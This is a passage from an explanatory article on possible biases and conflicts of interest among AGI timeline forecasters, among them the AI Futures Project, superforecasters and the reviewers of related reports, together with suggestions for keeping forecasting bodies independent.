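The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI development, and an early date makes that case more urgent. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, also works for a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the group's favor, Lifland ranked first in a RAND forecasting contest, and the group publicly assesses its own mistakes, which few company leaders do.

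Academic researchers and superforecasters have less to gain from predicting any particular date. But some may be reluctant to predict the end of their own profession, and Good Judgment sells human forecasts, which AI might replace. Most of these researchers and forecasters also spend far less time on the question than the AI Futures Project does.

Forecasts that look separate may share the same influences. Kokotajlo, Lifland and METR's Ajeya Cotra commented on Redwood Research's article about Anthropic's prediction, and Kokotajlo and Cotra also gave feedback on the RAND report. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting bodies be independent of the companies whose future they predict, and that outsiders test the most influential models. They also note that no AGI forecasts have resolved yet, so the field can't use them to check anyone's calibration.
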